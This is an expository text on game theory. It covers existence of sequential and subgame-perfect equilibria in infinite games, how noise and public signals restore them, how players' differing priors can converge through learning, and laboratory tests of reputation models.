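Players with the same information act as if they had the same beliefs, because a single net generates everyone's beliefs. For example, two uninformed observers of an unexpected price behave as if they had drawn the same conclusion from it. But a player's beliefs after an observation may not average to the belief held before it, although posteriors do in finite games. In the example with nature's number, suppose that player 1 trembles far more often than nature. Whatever number player 2 sees, player 2 then believes that player 1 chose it, despite having been sure before looking that player 1 had not chosen the number.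 The averaging property still holds if player 2 learns only which of finitely many intervals contains the number.

### What survives in the limit

The sender's game shows why Myerson and Reny work with approximate equilibria rather than exact ones. For any small ε > 0, a sender of type t can choose a = tε, and the receiver then matches the type. The sender loses ε and could gain no more than ε by choosing a different action. As ε goes to zero, the outcomes converge to one where a is always 0 and b always equals t. No strategies produce this outcome, since a receiver who always sees 0 cannot know t.

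Myerson and Reny call this loss of coordination *strategic entanglement*. They therefore take the limit of the probabilities of outcomes, and prove that such a limit exists whenever the approximate equilibria do. In finite games, these limits are exactly the outcome distributions of sequential equilibria. In infinite games, there may be no strategies that produce them, and they may be only *finitely additive*, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events need not add up to the probability of their union. Greinecker and colleagues consider finite additivity a serious practical drawback, because nobody can construct an explicit example of a distribution that is finitely but not countably additive.

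### Restoring coordination with a public coin

Games where everyone sees every action, and nobody has a private type, can also lose coordination in the limit. Christopher Harris, Philip Reny and Arthur Robson published an example in 1995. Fabbri and Moroni (2024), in *Dynamic Games with Noisy Informational Asymmetries*, give a version in which player A chooses a number a from the list 0, ±1, ±1/2, ±1/3 and so on, while player B chooses L or R. Players C and D see both choices and then each choose L or R. Both prefer L if a is negative and R if it is positive, and do not care if it is 0. Player B tries to guess what C will do, and gets:

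| | C chooses L | C chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **B chooses L** | 1 | −1 |
| **B chooses R** | −2 | 2 |

Player A gains |a| if B guesses wrong and loses |a| if B guesses right. A also always loses a²/2, and loses another 10 if C and D choose differently.

This game has no *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning strategies that form an equilibrium after every history that all players have seen. If B chose L more than half the time, A would choose a small positive number, C would choose R, and B would switch to R. If B chose R more than half the time, A would choose a small negative number and B would switch to L. So B must choose each with probability 1/2. Any nonzero a then gives A −a²/2, so A wants a to be as close to 0 as possible. Only 0 itself could be a best choice, and only if C and D are sure to agree after seeing it. Since they randomize separately, they can be sure to agree only if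 neither randomizes. But then B knows what C will do after L and after R. L gives B either 1 or −1 and R gives B either 2 or −2, so B prefers one of them and will not choose each with probability 1/2, as an equilibrium requires.

Adding a public coin toss before C and D move gives the game an equilibrium. When a is 0, C and D both choose L after heads and R after tails. B then expects 0 from either choice and is willing to randomize, while A gets 0 from choosing a = 0 and less from any other choice.

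Harris (1990), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves*, had already used this remedy in a game with two punters, two greyhounds and two referees. If the punters inject the greyhounds with any positive amount of a drug, the finishing times are random and the referees use them to agree on the winner. Without the drug, the dogs always tie and the referees have nothing to coordinate on. Harris proved that public signals before each stage guarantee a subgame-perfect equilibrium when everyone sees the history, action sets are compact, and everything varies continuously. If the action sets also do not depend on the history, then any limit of equilibria of ever finer grids is an equilibrium too.

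A public coin does not help in the sender's game, because it carries no information about the sender's type. Manelli instead lets the sender add a message that does not directly affect payoffs. Each type of sender can then choose a = 0 and report its type truthfully, and the receiver, who is indifferent at 0, can follow the report. Myerson and Reny caution that adding coins and messages may also create equilibria that are not even approximate equilibria of the original game.

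### Chance moves that replace the coin

Nature's ordinary moves can sometimes replace a public coin. He and Sun (2020), in *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information*, adapt a game by Erzo Luttmer and Thomas Mariotti to show how. Player 1 chooses a₁ between 0 and 1, and player 2 sees it and chooses a₂ from the same range. Nature then draws x uniformly from an interval centered on 0 that extends 2 + r − a₁ − a₂ in each direction, where r is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Players 3 and 4 move last. If x is below −r, their equilibrium choices give player 1 a payoff of 2a₁ and player 2 a payoff of a₂. If x is above r, player 1 gets a₁ and player 2 gets 2a₂. If x is between −r and r, players 3 and 4 have several equilibria, including one for each of these pairs of payoffs.

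Let r be 0. Unless a₁ and a₂ are both 1, x is equally likely to be positive or negative, so players 1 and 2 expect payoffs of 1.5a₁ and 1.5a₂, and both gain by moving closer to 1. But if both choose 1, the interval shrinks to a point and x must be 0. Player 2 then has a best reply to a₁ = 1 only if choosing 1 gives player 2 at least 1.5, and every equilibrium between players 3 and 4 that achieves this gives player 1 a payoff of 1. Player 1 would rather choose a number just below 1 and get almost 1.5. Since player 1 can always do better by choosing a number still closer to 1, no choice is best, and the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

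If r is positive, x still varies between −r and r when players 1 and 2 both choose 1. Players 3 and 4 can favor player 1 when x is negative and player 2 when it is positive. Players 1 and 2 then each expect 1.5 from choosing 1, and an equilibrium exists.

He and Sun prove a general version for continuous games with finitely or infinitely many stages. A subgame-perfect equilibrium exists if, after every history, each single outcome of nature's move has probability zero. This condition is not needed at stages where exactly one player moves. An equilibrium can fail to exist if the condition fails at even one point, as it does in the game with r = 0. Harris, Reny and Robson's coin is a special case in which nature's move affects only what players can coordinate on. These theorems assume that everyone sees the whole history, so they do not cover private types.

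### Noise in what players observe

Greinecker and colleagues trace all these failures to jumps in information. In their simplest example, one player makes a payment between 0 and 1 while another chooses 0 or 1. The payer then sees the product of the two numbers and guesses the other player's choice. The payer loses the payment, plus 1 if the guess is wrong, in which case the other player gains 1. Any positive payment reveals the choice, so a smaller one is always better, but a payment of zero reveals nothing. If the payer paid nothing, the other player could make the guess wrong half the time by choosing at random. The payer would then do better by paying 0.01, so the game has no Nash equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

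Noise can remove such jumps. In Fabbri and Moroni's version of the game with players A, B, C and D, C and D each see a with a separate error, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. In one equilibrium, A chooses 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The errors are too small to change the sign, so C and D both choose L when a is negative and R when it is positive. B chooses L or R with equal probability, and A gets −0.005. A can no longer gain by moving closer to 0, because C and D would sometimes disagree. At a = 0 they would disagree half the time, giving A an expected loss of 5 from disagreement.

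Fabbri and Moroni prove existence under a condition that extends Milgrom and Weber's to many stages. After any sequence of actions, the joint distribution of all the players' private signals so far must have a density relative to independent draws of each player's signals. This distribution must also change continuously with the earlier actions. Without noise, the game with players A, B, C and D violates the second requirement, because the signal "a is 0" has probability 1 when a is 0 and probability 0 for every other a, however close to 0. Adding separate normal or uniform errors, however small, to real-valued signals usually satisfies both requirements.

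The players then have an exact equilibrium that is subgame-perfect and robust to trembles. The game may last forever and types may come from a continuum, but each player can have only countably many actions. Another theorem covers firms that all see the state of demand, which has countably many possible values, while each firm privately sees its own cost. If the prior for each stage's costs depends only on the current state, and costs are independent across firms given that state, then under some continuity conditions there is an equilibrium in which each firm's choice depends only on current demand and its own current cost.

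Greinecker and colleagues allow a continuum of actions. They assume that payoffs are continuous in actions and that each signal has a density, relative to a fixed distribution, that changes continuously with past actions. Their proof moves these densities into the payoffs, as in Kojevnikov and Song's surrogate game. The signals are then independent, and a fixed-point theorem applies.

The proof uses an unusual kind of tremble. For each stage k at which a player moves, the player must, with probability 1/nᵏ, follow a strategy that spreads its choices over all available actions until stage k, and may choose freely from then on. Because longer trembles are much rarer, the probability that the player is still trembling once play has reached a given stage is at most 1/n. With n = 100 and payoffs between 0 and 1, the restriction lowers the player's expected payoff by at most 0.01. As n grows, the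 strategies converge to a sequential equilibrium in actual strategies, not merely to a distribution over outcomes.

The result can also narrow down predictions, as an application to two firms shows. Suppose neither firm has costs and the price is 12 minus their total quantity. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's quantity before choosing, the first produces 6, the second produces 3, and the first earns 18. Kyle Bagwell argued in 1995 that even slight noise in this observation eliminates the advantage of moving first. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the second firm is already sure of the first firm's quantity and does not respond to small changes in the signal, so the first firm produces 4 again. But this equilibrium requires the second firm to respond suboptimally to signals that only a quantity near 6 could produce. Greinecker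 and colleagues prove that when the noise has a small enough range, the first firm earns nearly 18 or more in every sequential equilibrium, so every such equilibrium must involve randomization.

These results do not cover games in which everyone exactly observes an action chosen from a continuum, though Myerson and Reny's theorem allows such games. The prior also passes differently from one stage to the next. If each player sees a past price with a separate error, that player's reading becomes part of their type, like the second entrant's private report in the entry game. Greinecker and colleagues add that their limit strategies do not come with limit beliefs under which every choice is exactly optimal.

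### Nested information over several stages

Jacobovic and Solan, who proved that one-stage games with nested information have approximate equilibria, also considered games with several stages. They describe one case that backward induction settles, in which the players' information is nested at every stage and the least-informed player learns at each stage everything the best-informed player knew at the one before. As with periodic revelation, no private information lasts for more than one stage. If payoffs are also continuous in actions and action sets are compact, then an ex ante ε-equilibrium exists for every positive ε.

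Without this delayed sharing, the craftsman may keep a secret for many stages. In April 2024 Jacobovic and Solan left open whether nested information alone is enough to guarantee an approximate equilibrium, and conjectured that it is not. They raised the same question for *stopping games*, in which each player decides when to quit.

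## Can experience create a common prior that nobody announced?

Players who share a prior, know one another's strategies and see the same actions will also share a posterior. But often nobody has told the players a prior. Two firms entering an unfamiliar industry may have no figures on how many incumbents are strong, and they may guess differently. Experience might bring their guesses together. We can study mathematically whether it must, by working out how the same evidence affects different beliefs, but learning whether it does in practice requires data on what people observe and how they interpret it.

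In the most favorable case, two entrants watch a long series of incumbents from the same population and find out for certain whether each one was strong. Neither knows what share of the population is strong. A *Beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient way to describe such uncertainty. It gives the next incumbent a probability a/(a + b) of being strong, as if the entrant had already seen a strong incumbents and b weak ones. After k strong types in n draws, this probability becomes

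(a + k) / (a + b + n).

Entrant 1 starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every share as equally likely. Entrant 2 starts with Beta(8, 2) and expects most incumbents to be strong. Their estimates then develop as follows:

| | Entrant 1 | Entrant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Before any draws** | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| **After 30 strong types in 100 draws** | 0.304 | 0.345 |
| **After 300 strong types in 1,000 draws** | 0.300 | 0.305 |

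In the one-stage entry game, an entrant does better by entering if the probability that the incumbent is strong is below 1/2. Entrant 2 would have stayed out at first, but after 100 draws both entrants would enter.

The two oil firms that interpreted every soil test in the same way always had odds that differed by a factor of four. A similar factor persists between the entrants. Entrant 2's odds for a share of 0.31 against a share of 0.29 are always about 1.55 times entrant 1's. But as evidence accumulates, both entrants' beliefs concentrate on an ever narrower range of shares, and within a narrow range the factor is close to 1. Between 0.301 and 0.299, for example, it is only about 1.04. The oil firms could come close to agreement only by becoming certain, but the entrants can nearly agree on the share and still be quite unsure about the next incumbent, as players with a common prior usually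 are.

The two entrants' beliefs about the same third player still differ, so they cannot have an exact common prior. With only two players and independent types, different estimates would not be a problem. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine observe in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (2002) that a player's prior about its own type does not affect its choices when it knows that type. A common prior can therefore use player 2's belief as the distribution of player 1's type, and player 1's belief as the distribution of player 2's type.

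### When opinions merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about the *merging of opinions*. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* states it for two people who start with different beliefs about an endless stream of data and then see the same data. Their beliefs are probability distributions, P and Q, over infinite streams. If every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P, then with probability 1 according to Q, the two people's beliefs about the entire future converge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both people assign probability 1 to this convergence.

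The two entrants' Beta distributions meet the condition in both directions, because both cover all shares between 0 and 1. The condition is strong because it applies even to events that would take infinitely many observations to verify. Suppose one entrant is certain the share is 0.3 and another is certain it is 0.4. Both think any finite record is possible, so neither will ever see something it had ruled out. But the first is certain that the long-run share will be 0.3, while the second gives this probability zero. This violates the condition, and the entrants will go on predicting 0.3 and 0.4 forever.

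Players may not need the theorem's full conclusion. If the share is 0.3, an entrant who starts with Beta(1, 1) will eventually make almost the same prediction about the next incumbent's type as an entrant who was always certain of 0.3. Their beliefs about the entire future never merge, because a continuous distribution gives probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 0.3. But agreement about the next incumbent's type is enough for a one-stage game against that incumbent.

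### Learning how others will play

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied the merging theorem to infinitely repeated games in 1993. The data are now the players' own actions, and the argument has four steps:

1. Each player starts with a belief about the others' strategies for the whole repeated game, and chooses a best reply to it.
2. The strategies that the players actually use determine the true probability of every possible history. Each player's belief implies its own probabilities for the same histories.
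3. If a player gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true strategies, the merging theorem applies, and the player's predictions become nearly correct.
4. All the players are then choosing best replies to nearly correct predictions, so their play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The players only have to learn to predict what they will observe. They do not need to have a common prior or find out one another's types.

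*Fixed points in mortal population games*, an online post about learning in games, calls the condition in the third step the "grain of truth" requirement and stresses that it is strict. Suppose an entrant treats an incumbent's responses as independent draws with an unknown probability of a fight, and starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior. If the incumbent fights every other time, the entrant's prediction settles near 0.5, although the true probability of a fight is always 0 or 1. The entrant's prior assigns probability zero to endless alternation.

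If a player allows for more patterns, its best reply may also become more complicated and fall outside the patterns its opponent allows for. The post cites a result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young on two-player repeated games with uncertain payoffs. In all but a negligible set of these games, rational players fail to learn each other's strategies and do not converge to a Nash equilibrium. The reason may be the same as in matching pennies, where both players randomize evenly in equilibrium, but a player who thinks heads even slightly more likely than tails has a single best reply. An opponent who learned to predict this reply would change its own behavior, which would make the first player's prediction wrong.

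### Seeing actions but not types

Both entrants in the favorable case saw the incumbents' types. If they see only actions, they have to learn two things at once, how common each type is and what each type does. Suppose they have an unlimited record of how incumbents respond to a first entrant, that 40 percent of these incumbents fight, and that strong ones always do. Each of the following beliefs fits the record perfectly:

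| Share of strong incumbents | Probability that a weak incumbent fights | Overall share of fights | Probability that an incumbent that fights is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 1/4 |
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

They give the next stage very different priors, but more data of the same kind would never distinguish them. A record of the last stage would help an observer who knows the incumbents' payoffs, because only a strong incumbent fights when nobody is left to deter.

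Dekel and colleagues analyze such situations with the concept of *self-confirming equilibrium*. Nature draws new types in every round from a fixed distribution p, which the players do not know. In equilibrium, each player chooses optimally given what it believes about the types and about the others' strategies, and these beliefs correctly predict everything the player observes. Write μ̂ᵢ for player i's belief about the types, and σ̂₋ᵢ for what it thinks the others do. For each observation that player i could make after its own type and action,

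Σ μ̂ᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) σ̂₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ) = Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over the types and actions that would lead to that observation. The left side is how often the player expects to see it, and the right side is how often it really occurs. If players see all the types, this condition forces their beliefs about the types to be correct. If they see nothing, it allows any beliefs at all.

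Wrong beliefs can persist without doing any harm. Suppose player C learns whether the state is L or R, which are equally likely, and earns 1 by choosing the matching action, l or r. Two other players can each take a safe 3/4 or place a bet. The first wins 1 if C chooses l, the second wins 1 if C chooses r, and a losing bet pays 0. If the first gives L probability 0.9, the second gives R probability 0.9, and both know C's strategy, both will bet, each expecting 0.9. But if they watch C's choices over many rounds, they will learn that each bet wins only half the time, and both will take the 3/4. The first may still wrongly believe that L has probability 0.9, provided it also thinks that C chooses l only five times out of nine when the state is L and never when it is R, but this mistake no longer affects what the player does.

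Dekel and colleagues prove in general that, when everyone sees the actions and no player's payoff depends on another's type, players who have learned from experience behave as they would in an equilibrium with the correct common prior. Dekel and colleagues use this result to criticize models in which players know one another's strategies but disagree about the distribution of types. If players learned the strategies from experience, the same experience would usually have corrected their beliefs about types, or at least made the disagreement irrelevant. If they observed too little for that, they may not have learned the strategies either. The criticism is aimed at this particular kind of model, and Dekel and colleagues accept that some situations are better modeled without a common prior.

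When payoffs do depend on other players' types, mistaken beliefs can lower a player's payoff. In another example, player R has type +1 with probability 2/3 and type −1 with probability 1/3, and always chooses the action, +1 or −1, that equals its type. Player C also chooses +1 or −1, and its payoff is the product of R's type and both actions. R's type times R's action is always 1, so C should choose +1. But suppose C sees only R's actions, two thirds of which are +1. C may know the distribution of types and still believe that R chooses +1 when its type is −1 and tosses a coin when its type is +1. That would also produce +1 two thirds of the time, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Under this belief, R's type times R's action averages −1/3, so C chooses −1 and loses 1 in every round.

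C could have discovered its mistake from its own payoffs, but players cannot always do this. Dekel and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose A or B. In state 1, both win 1 if both choose A. In state 2, both win 1 if their choices differ. Otherwise they get nothing. Suppose state 1 occurs one time in ten, but each player believes that it occurs nine times in ten and that the other always chooses B. Each then expects to win one time in ten with A and never with B, so both choose A. They do win one time in ten, but only because each player's mistake about the state offsets the mistake about the other's choice. They would win nine times in ten if one of them switched to B. If they saw each other's actions, they would notice that their beliefs were wrong.

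Learning may also stop because nobody tries the action that would teach them something. Suppose player 2 always chooses Left, but player 1 does not know this. Player 1 can stay out and get 0, or go in and get the following payoffs:

| Type of player 1 | Player 2 chooses Left | Player 2 chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Brave** | 1 | 2 |
| **Timid** | 2 | −1 |

A brave player 1 goes in regardless of its beliefs and learns from its payoff that player 2 chooses Left. If nature redraws player 1's type each round, player 1 learns this while brave and then goes in when timid too. If the type is permanent, a timid player 1 who expects Right stays out forever and never learns that player 2 chooses Left. So brave and timid players can have very different beliefs after the same number of rounds. When player 1's type is permanent, the other players may work out which type nature drew, but they can't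 learn how likely that draw was.

### Doubts about what the evidence means

Two observers who see the same evidence may interpret it differently. In 2016 Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved that very small doubts about the meaning of signals can lead to large and permanent disagreement.

Suppose that an incumbent has a permanent type, strong or weak, and that two entrants both think it is strong with probability 0.2. They read an endless series of press reports, each of which calls the incumbent strong or weak. Entrant 1 is almost sure that the reports are right about 70 percent of the time. It gives probability 0.99 to the long-run share of "strong" reports being within 0.01 of 0.70 if the incumbent is strong, and within 0.01 of 0.30 if the incumbent is weak. It gives the remaining 0.01 to the possibility that the reports work in some other way, in which case any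 share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Entrant 2 has the same beliefs, but with 0.74 and 0.26 in place of 0.70 and 0.30.

Suppose that in the long run 74 percent of the reports say "strong". Each entrant's odds that the incumbent is strong are then the prior odds of 1/4, multiplied by

f(0.74 | strong) / f(0.74 | weak),

where f is the density that the entrant gives to this share of reports. Entrant 2 expected about 0.74 from a strong incumbent, so its ratio is (0.99/0.02 + 0.01) / 0.01 = 4,951, and it ends up more than 99.9 percent sure that the incumbent is strong. Entrant 1 did not expect 0.74 from either type. Both densities are 0.01, the ratio is 1, and its belief stays at 0.2.

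If the entrants reserve one in a million for other possibilities instead of 0.01, entrant 1 still learns nothing and entrant 2 becomes even more certain. The gap between 0.70 and 0.74 can also be much smaller, as long as the entrants' margins of 0.01 shrink faster than the gap.

This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, whose theorem is about future data. Both entrants come to expect that 74 percent of future reports will be "strong", but they disagree about the incumbent's type, which never appears in the data. The players need a common prior over types, and agreement about future reports supplies one only if they also agree on how reports depend on types.

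### Learning the truth without common knowledge

Even if every player learns the right prior, it may not be common knowledge, and Rubinstein's e-mail game showed how much that can matter.

In 2008 Martin Cripps, Jeffrey Ely, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson asked whether players who learn the same fact from private signals also learn it in common. *Common learning* means that the fact becomes approximate common knowledge: each player is nearly certain of it, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on through every level. They proved that two players learn in common if each has finitely many possible signals and the signals are independent from one period to the next.

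The proof shows that unusual evidence matters less at each further level. Suppose that in good conditions each player receives a favorable signal 90 percent of the time. In each period, player 2's signal copies player 1's with probability 1/2; otherwise it is a fresh draw. If player 1 has seen only 80 favorable signals in 100 but is still convinced that conditions are good, it expects player 2 to have seen about 1/2 × 80 + 1/2 × 90 = 85. A player 2 who had seen 85 would in turn expect player 1 to have seen 87.5. Each step halves the distance from the normal 90, so if player 1's own evidence is convincing, the evidence it attributes to player 2 is even more convincing.

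With infinitely many possible signals, the distance may not shrink in this way, and Cripps and colleagues gave an example where each player learns the truth but common learning fails. Public data avoid this problem because if everyone sees the same record, and it is common knowledge how everyone interprets it, each player can calculate what the others have concluded.

### Playing while the distribution is unknown

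Players may have to act long before they have learned the distribution. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, model what they do in the meantime. The players know that the distribution of types belongs to a certain family, such as normal distributions with a given variance, but they do not know the value of a parameter ζ, such as the mean. Each player has its own prior over ζ. Every round then has the same steps:

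1. Nature draws all the types from the true distribution, independently of earlier rounds, and each player sees its own.
2. The players choose actions that form an equilibrium given their current beliefs about ζ.
3. All the types become public, and every player updates its belief about ζ by Bayes' rule.

The players' priors can differ, but Tao and Xu assume that everyone knows everyone else's prior and attitude to risk. Without this assumption, the players would need beliefs about one another's beliefs about ζ, and Harsanyi's regress would return. So the model does not need a common prior over types, but it does need common knowledge of the players' priors. Tao and Xu also assume that the players are *myopic*, meaning they care only about the current round, so they have no reason to build a reputation.

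They propose two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, players treat uncertainty about their rivals' types separately from uncertainty about the distribution. For each possible ζ, a player works out the risk from its rivals' types, and then combines these results using its belief about ζ. In the second, the player averages over ζ first, which gives a single predictive distribution of types,

qᵢ(t) = ∫ p(t; ζ) mᵢ(ζ) dζ,

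where mᵢ is the density of player i's belief about ζ. It then conditions qᵢ on its own type and applies a single measure of risk.

The two methods can differ even for players who care only about expected payoffs. Suppose two firms come from a population with an unknown share of strong types, and firm 1's belief about the share is Beta(1, 1). Under the first method, firm 1 believes its rival is strong with probability 1/2, whatever its own type. Under the second, the probability is 2/3 if firm 1 is strong and 1/3 if it is weak, because its own type is evidence about the population. The second method gives the usual interim belief of a Bayesian game. After 30 strong types in 100 draws, the difference nearly disappears. The first method then gives 0.304, and the second gives 0.311 if firm 1 is strong and 0.301 if it is weak.

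The second method also lets us check how close two firms come to having a common prior. If a firm's belief about the share is Beta(a, b), its odds ratio for the rival's type is (a + 1)(b + 1)/(ab). A common prior would require both firms to have the same ratio. With the initial beliefs from the favorable case, the ratios develop as follows:

| | Firm with Beta(1, 1) | Firm with Beta(8, 2) |
|---|---|---|
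| **Before any draws** | 4 | 1.69 |
| **After 30 strong types in 100 draws** | 1.047 | 1.041 |
| **After 300 strong types in 1,000 draws** | 1.0048 | 1.0047 |

The firms still narrowly fail the exact test after 1,000 draws. Both ratios approach 1, the ratio for independent types, because a firm that knows the share learns nothing more from its own type.

Tao and Xu prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist in every round if types and actions lie in closed and bounded ranges, beliefs vary continuously with a player's own type, and each player's loss curves upward strongly enough in its own action. As in Su and Xu's theorem, the equilibrium is unique if rivals have a weak enough effect. For risk-neutral firms that set prices, it is enough that the combined effect of rivals' prices on a firm's demand is less than twice the effect of its own price. Risk aversion makes this sufficient condition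 stricter.

Their main result compares the strategies fᵗ that the players use in round t with the strategies f* that they would use if they knew the true distribution. In the standard case, for any small probability ε,

P(‖fᵗ − f*‖ ≤ C / √(t − 1)) ≥ 1 − ε

for all rounds t after some round T. The expression on the left of the inequality inside the brackets is the largest difference in any player's action for any type. Four times as much experience therefore halves the bound. The bound applies to finite numbers of rounds, not just to the limit, but C and T depend on ε and on details of the game, so the formula alone does not tell players how long to wait. Tao and Xu also assume, rather than prove, that each player's belief about ζ concentrates around the truth at a known rate. This excludes a player whose prior rules out the true value.

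In a simulation, two firms compete on price. Costs lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the true parameter is 1. One firm's prior for it centers on 0.65 and the other's on 1.35. Across 200 runs, the median error in prices falls from about 0.02 after one round to 0.0008 after 500. This 25-fold improvement is close to the 22-fold improvement that the square-root formula implies. The gap between the two kinds of equilibrium shrinks much faster, from 0.02 to 0.00008.

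The prices are nearly right even after one round. The larger typical error in a firm's belief about the parameter is still about 0.26, but it has little effect on prices. With a correlation of 0.5, a firm's own cost supplies half of its estimate of its rival's cost, so the error in that estimate is 0.13. The rival's price moves by about half as much as its cost, and the firm's best price moves by a third of any change in the rival's expected price, so the error in the firm's price is about 0.02. In the entry game, by contrast, a small error near a probability of 1/2 can change the decision from entering to staying out.

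### Announced priors in the laboratory

Experimenters can announce the probabilities of players' types and then see whether people behave as if they believed them. Camerer and Weigelt (1988) did this with a lending game in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*. One subject decides whether to lend, and the borrower of any loan decides whether to repay it or renege. They play eight times in a row. The experimenters usually set the payoffs so that the borrower would prefer to renege, but with a small probability they made repaying the better choice.

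The theory predicts much the same behavior as in Kreps and Wilson's entry game. Borrowers who would rather renege should pay back at first, to look like the type that prefers to pay back, and then renege more and more often as the end approaches. After many repetitions of the eight-period game, subjects behaved roughly this way, but borrowers paid back more often than predicted and continued to do so later in the game.

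Camerer and Weigelt found that this behavior would be rational if lenders added 0.17 to the announced probability that the borrower prefers to pay back. They called this addition a "homemade" prior because the subjects brought it with them. Such an addition can matter a lot in the entry game, where Kreps and Wilson's threshold is (1/2)ⁿ for n remaining entrants. A prior of 0.10 deters entry until only three entrants remain, while a prior of 0.27 deters every entrant but the last.

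A homemade prior can be accurate. Experimenters control what subjects earn, but some borrowers may dislike breaking a promise even when they would earn more by doing so. The true share of borrowers who prefer to pay back would then be higher than the announced share, and lenders who learned this from experience would be right to depart from the announcement. But the figure of 0.17 is the prior that would make the observed play rational, so it shows what lenders believed only if the rest of the theory is correct.

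A later experiment gives reason to doubt this. Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a version of the same lending game and obtained similar results with Camerer and Weigelt's parameters. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behavior changed systematically, but in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction.

The theory's predictions about such changes can be surprising. Suppose that, in the two-stage entry game with a prior of 1/5, keeping the second entrant out became worth 4 to a weak incumbent instead of 2. In equilibrium, weak incumbents would fight exactly as often as before, because their behavior has to keep the second entrant's belief after a fight at 1/2. The second entrant would change its behavior, staying out after a fight only a quarter of the time, which keeps the weak incumbent indifferent (−1 + 1/4 × 4 = 0).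 If the prior were somewhat higher, weak incumbents would fight more often, but the second entrant would still stay out a quarter of the time. A homemade prior therefore could not explain a second entrant who stayed out more often when deterrence became more valuable.

Neral and Ochs likewise found that a homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could not reconcile their own results with the theory. Their estimates of the homemade prior were also inconsistent with Camerer and Weigelt's, although the two should have been similar if subjects had simply added a fixed amount to the announced probability. Subjects in both experiments responded to reputation, but the results do not show that they adopted the announced prior and updated it as the theory predicts.
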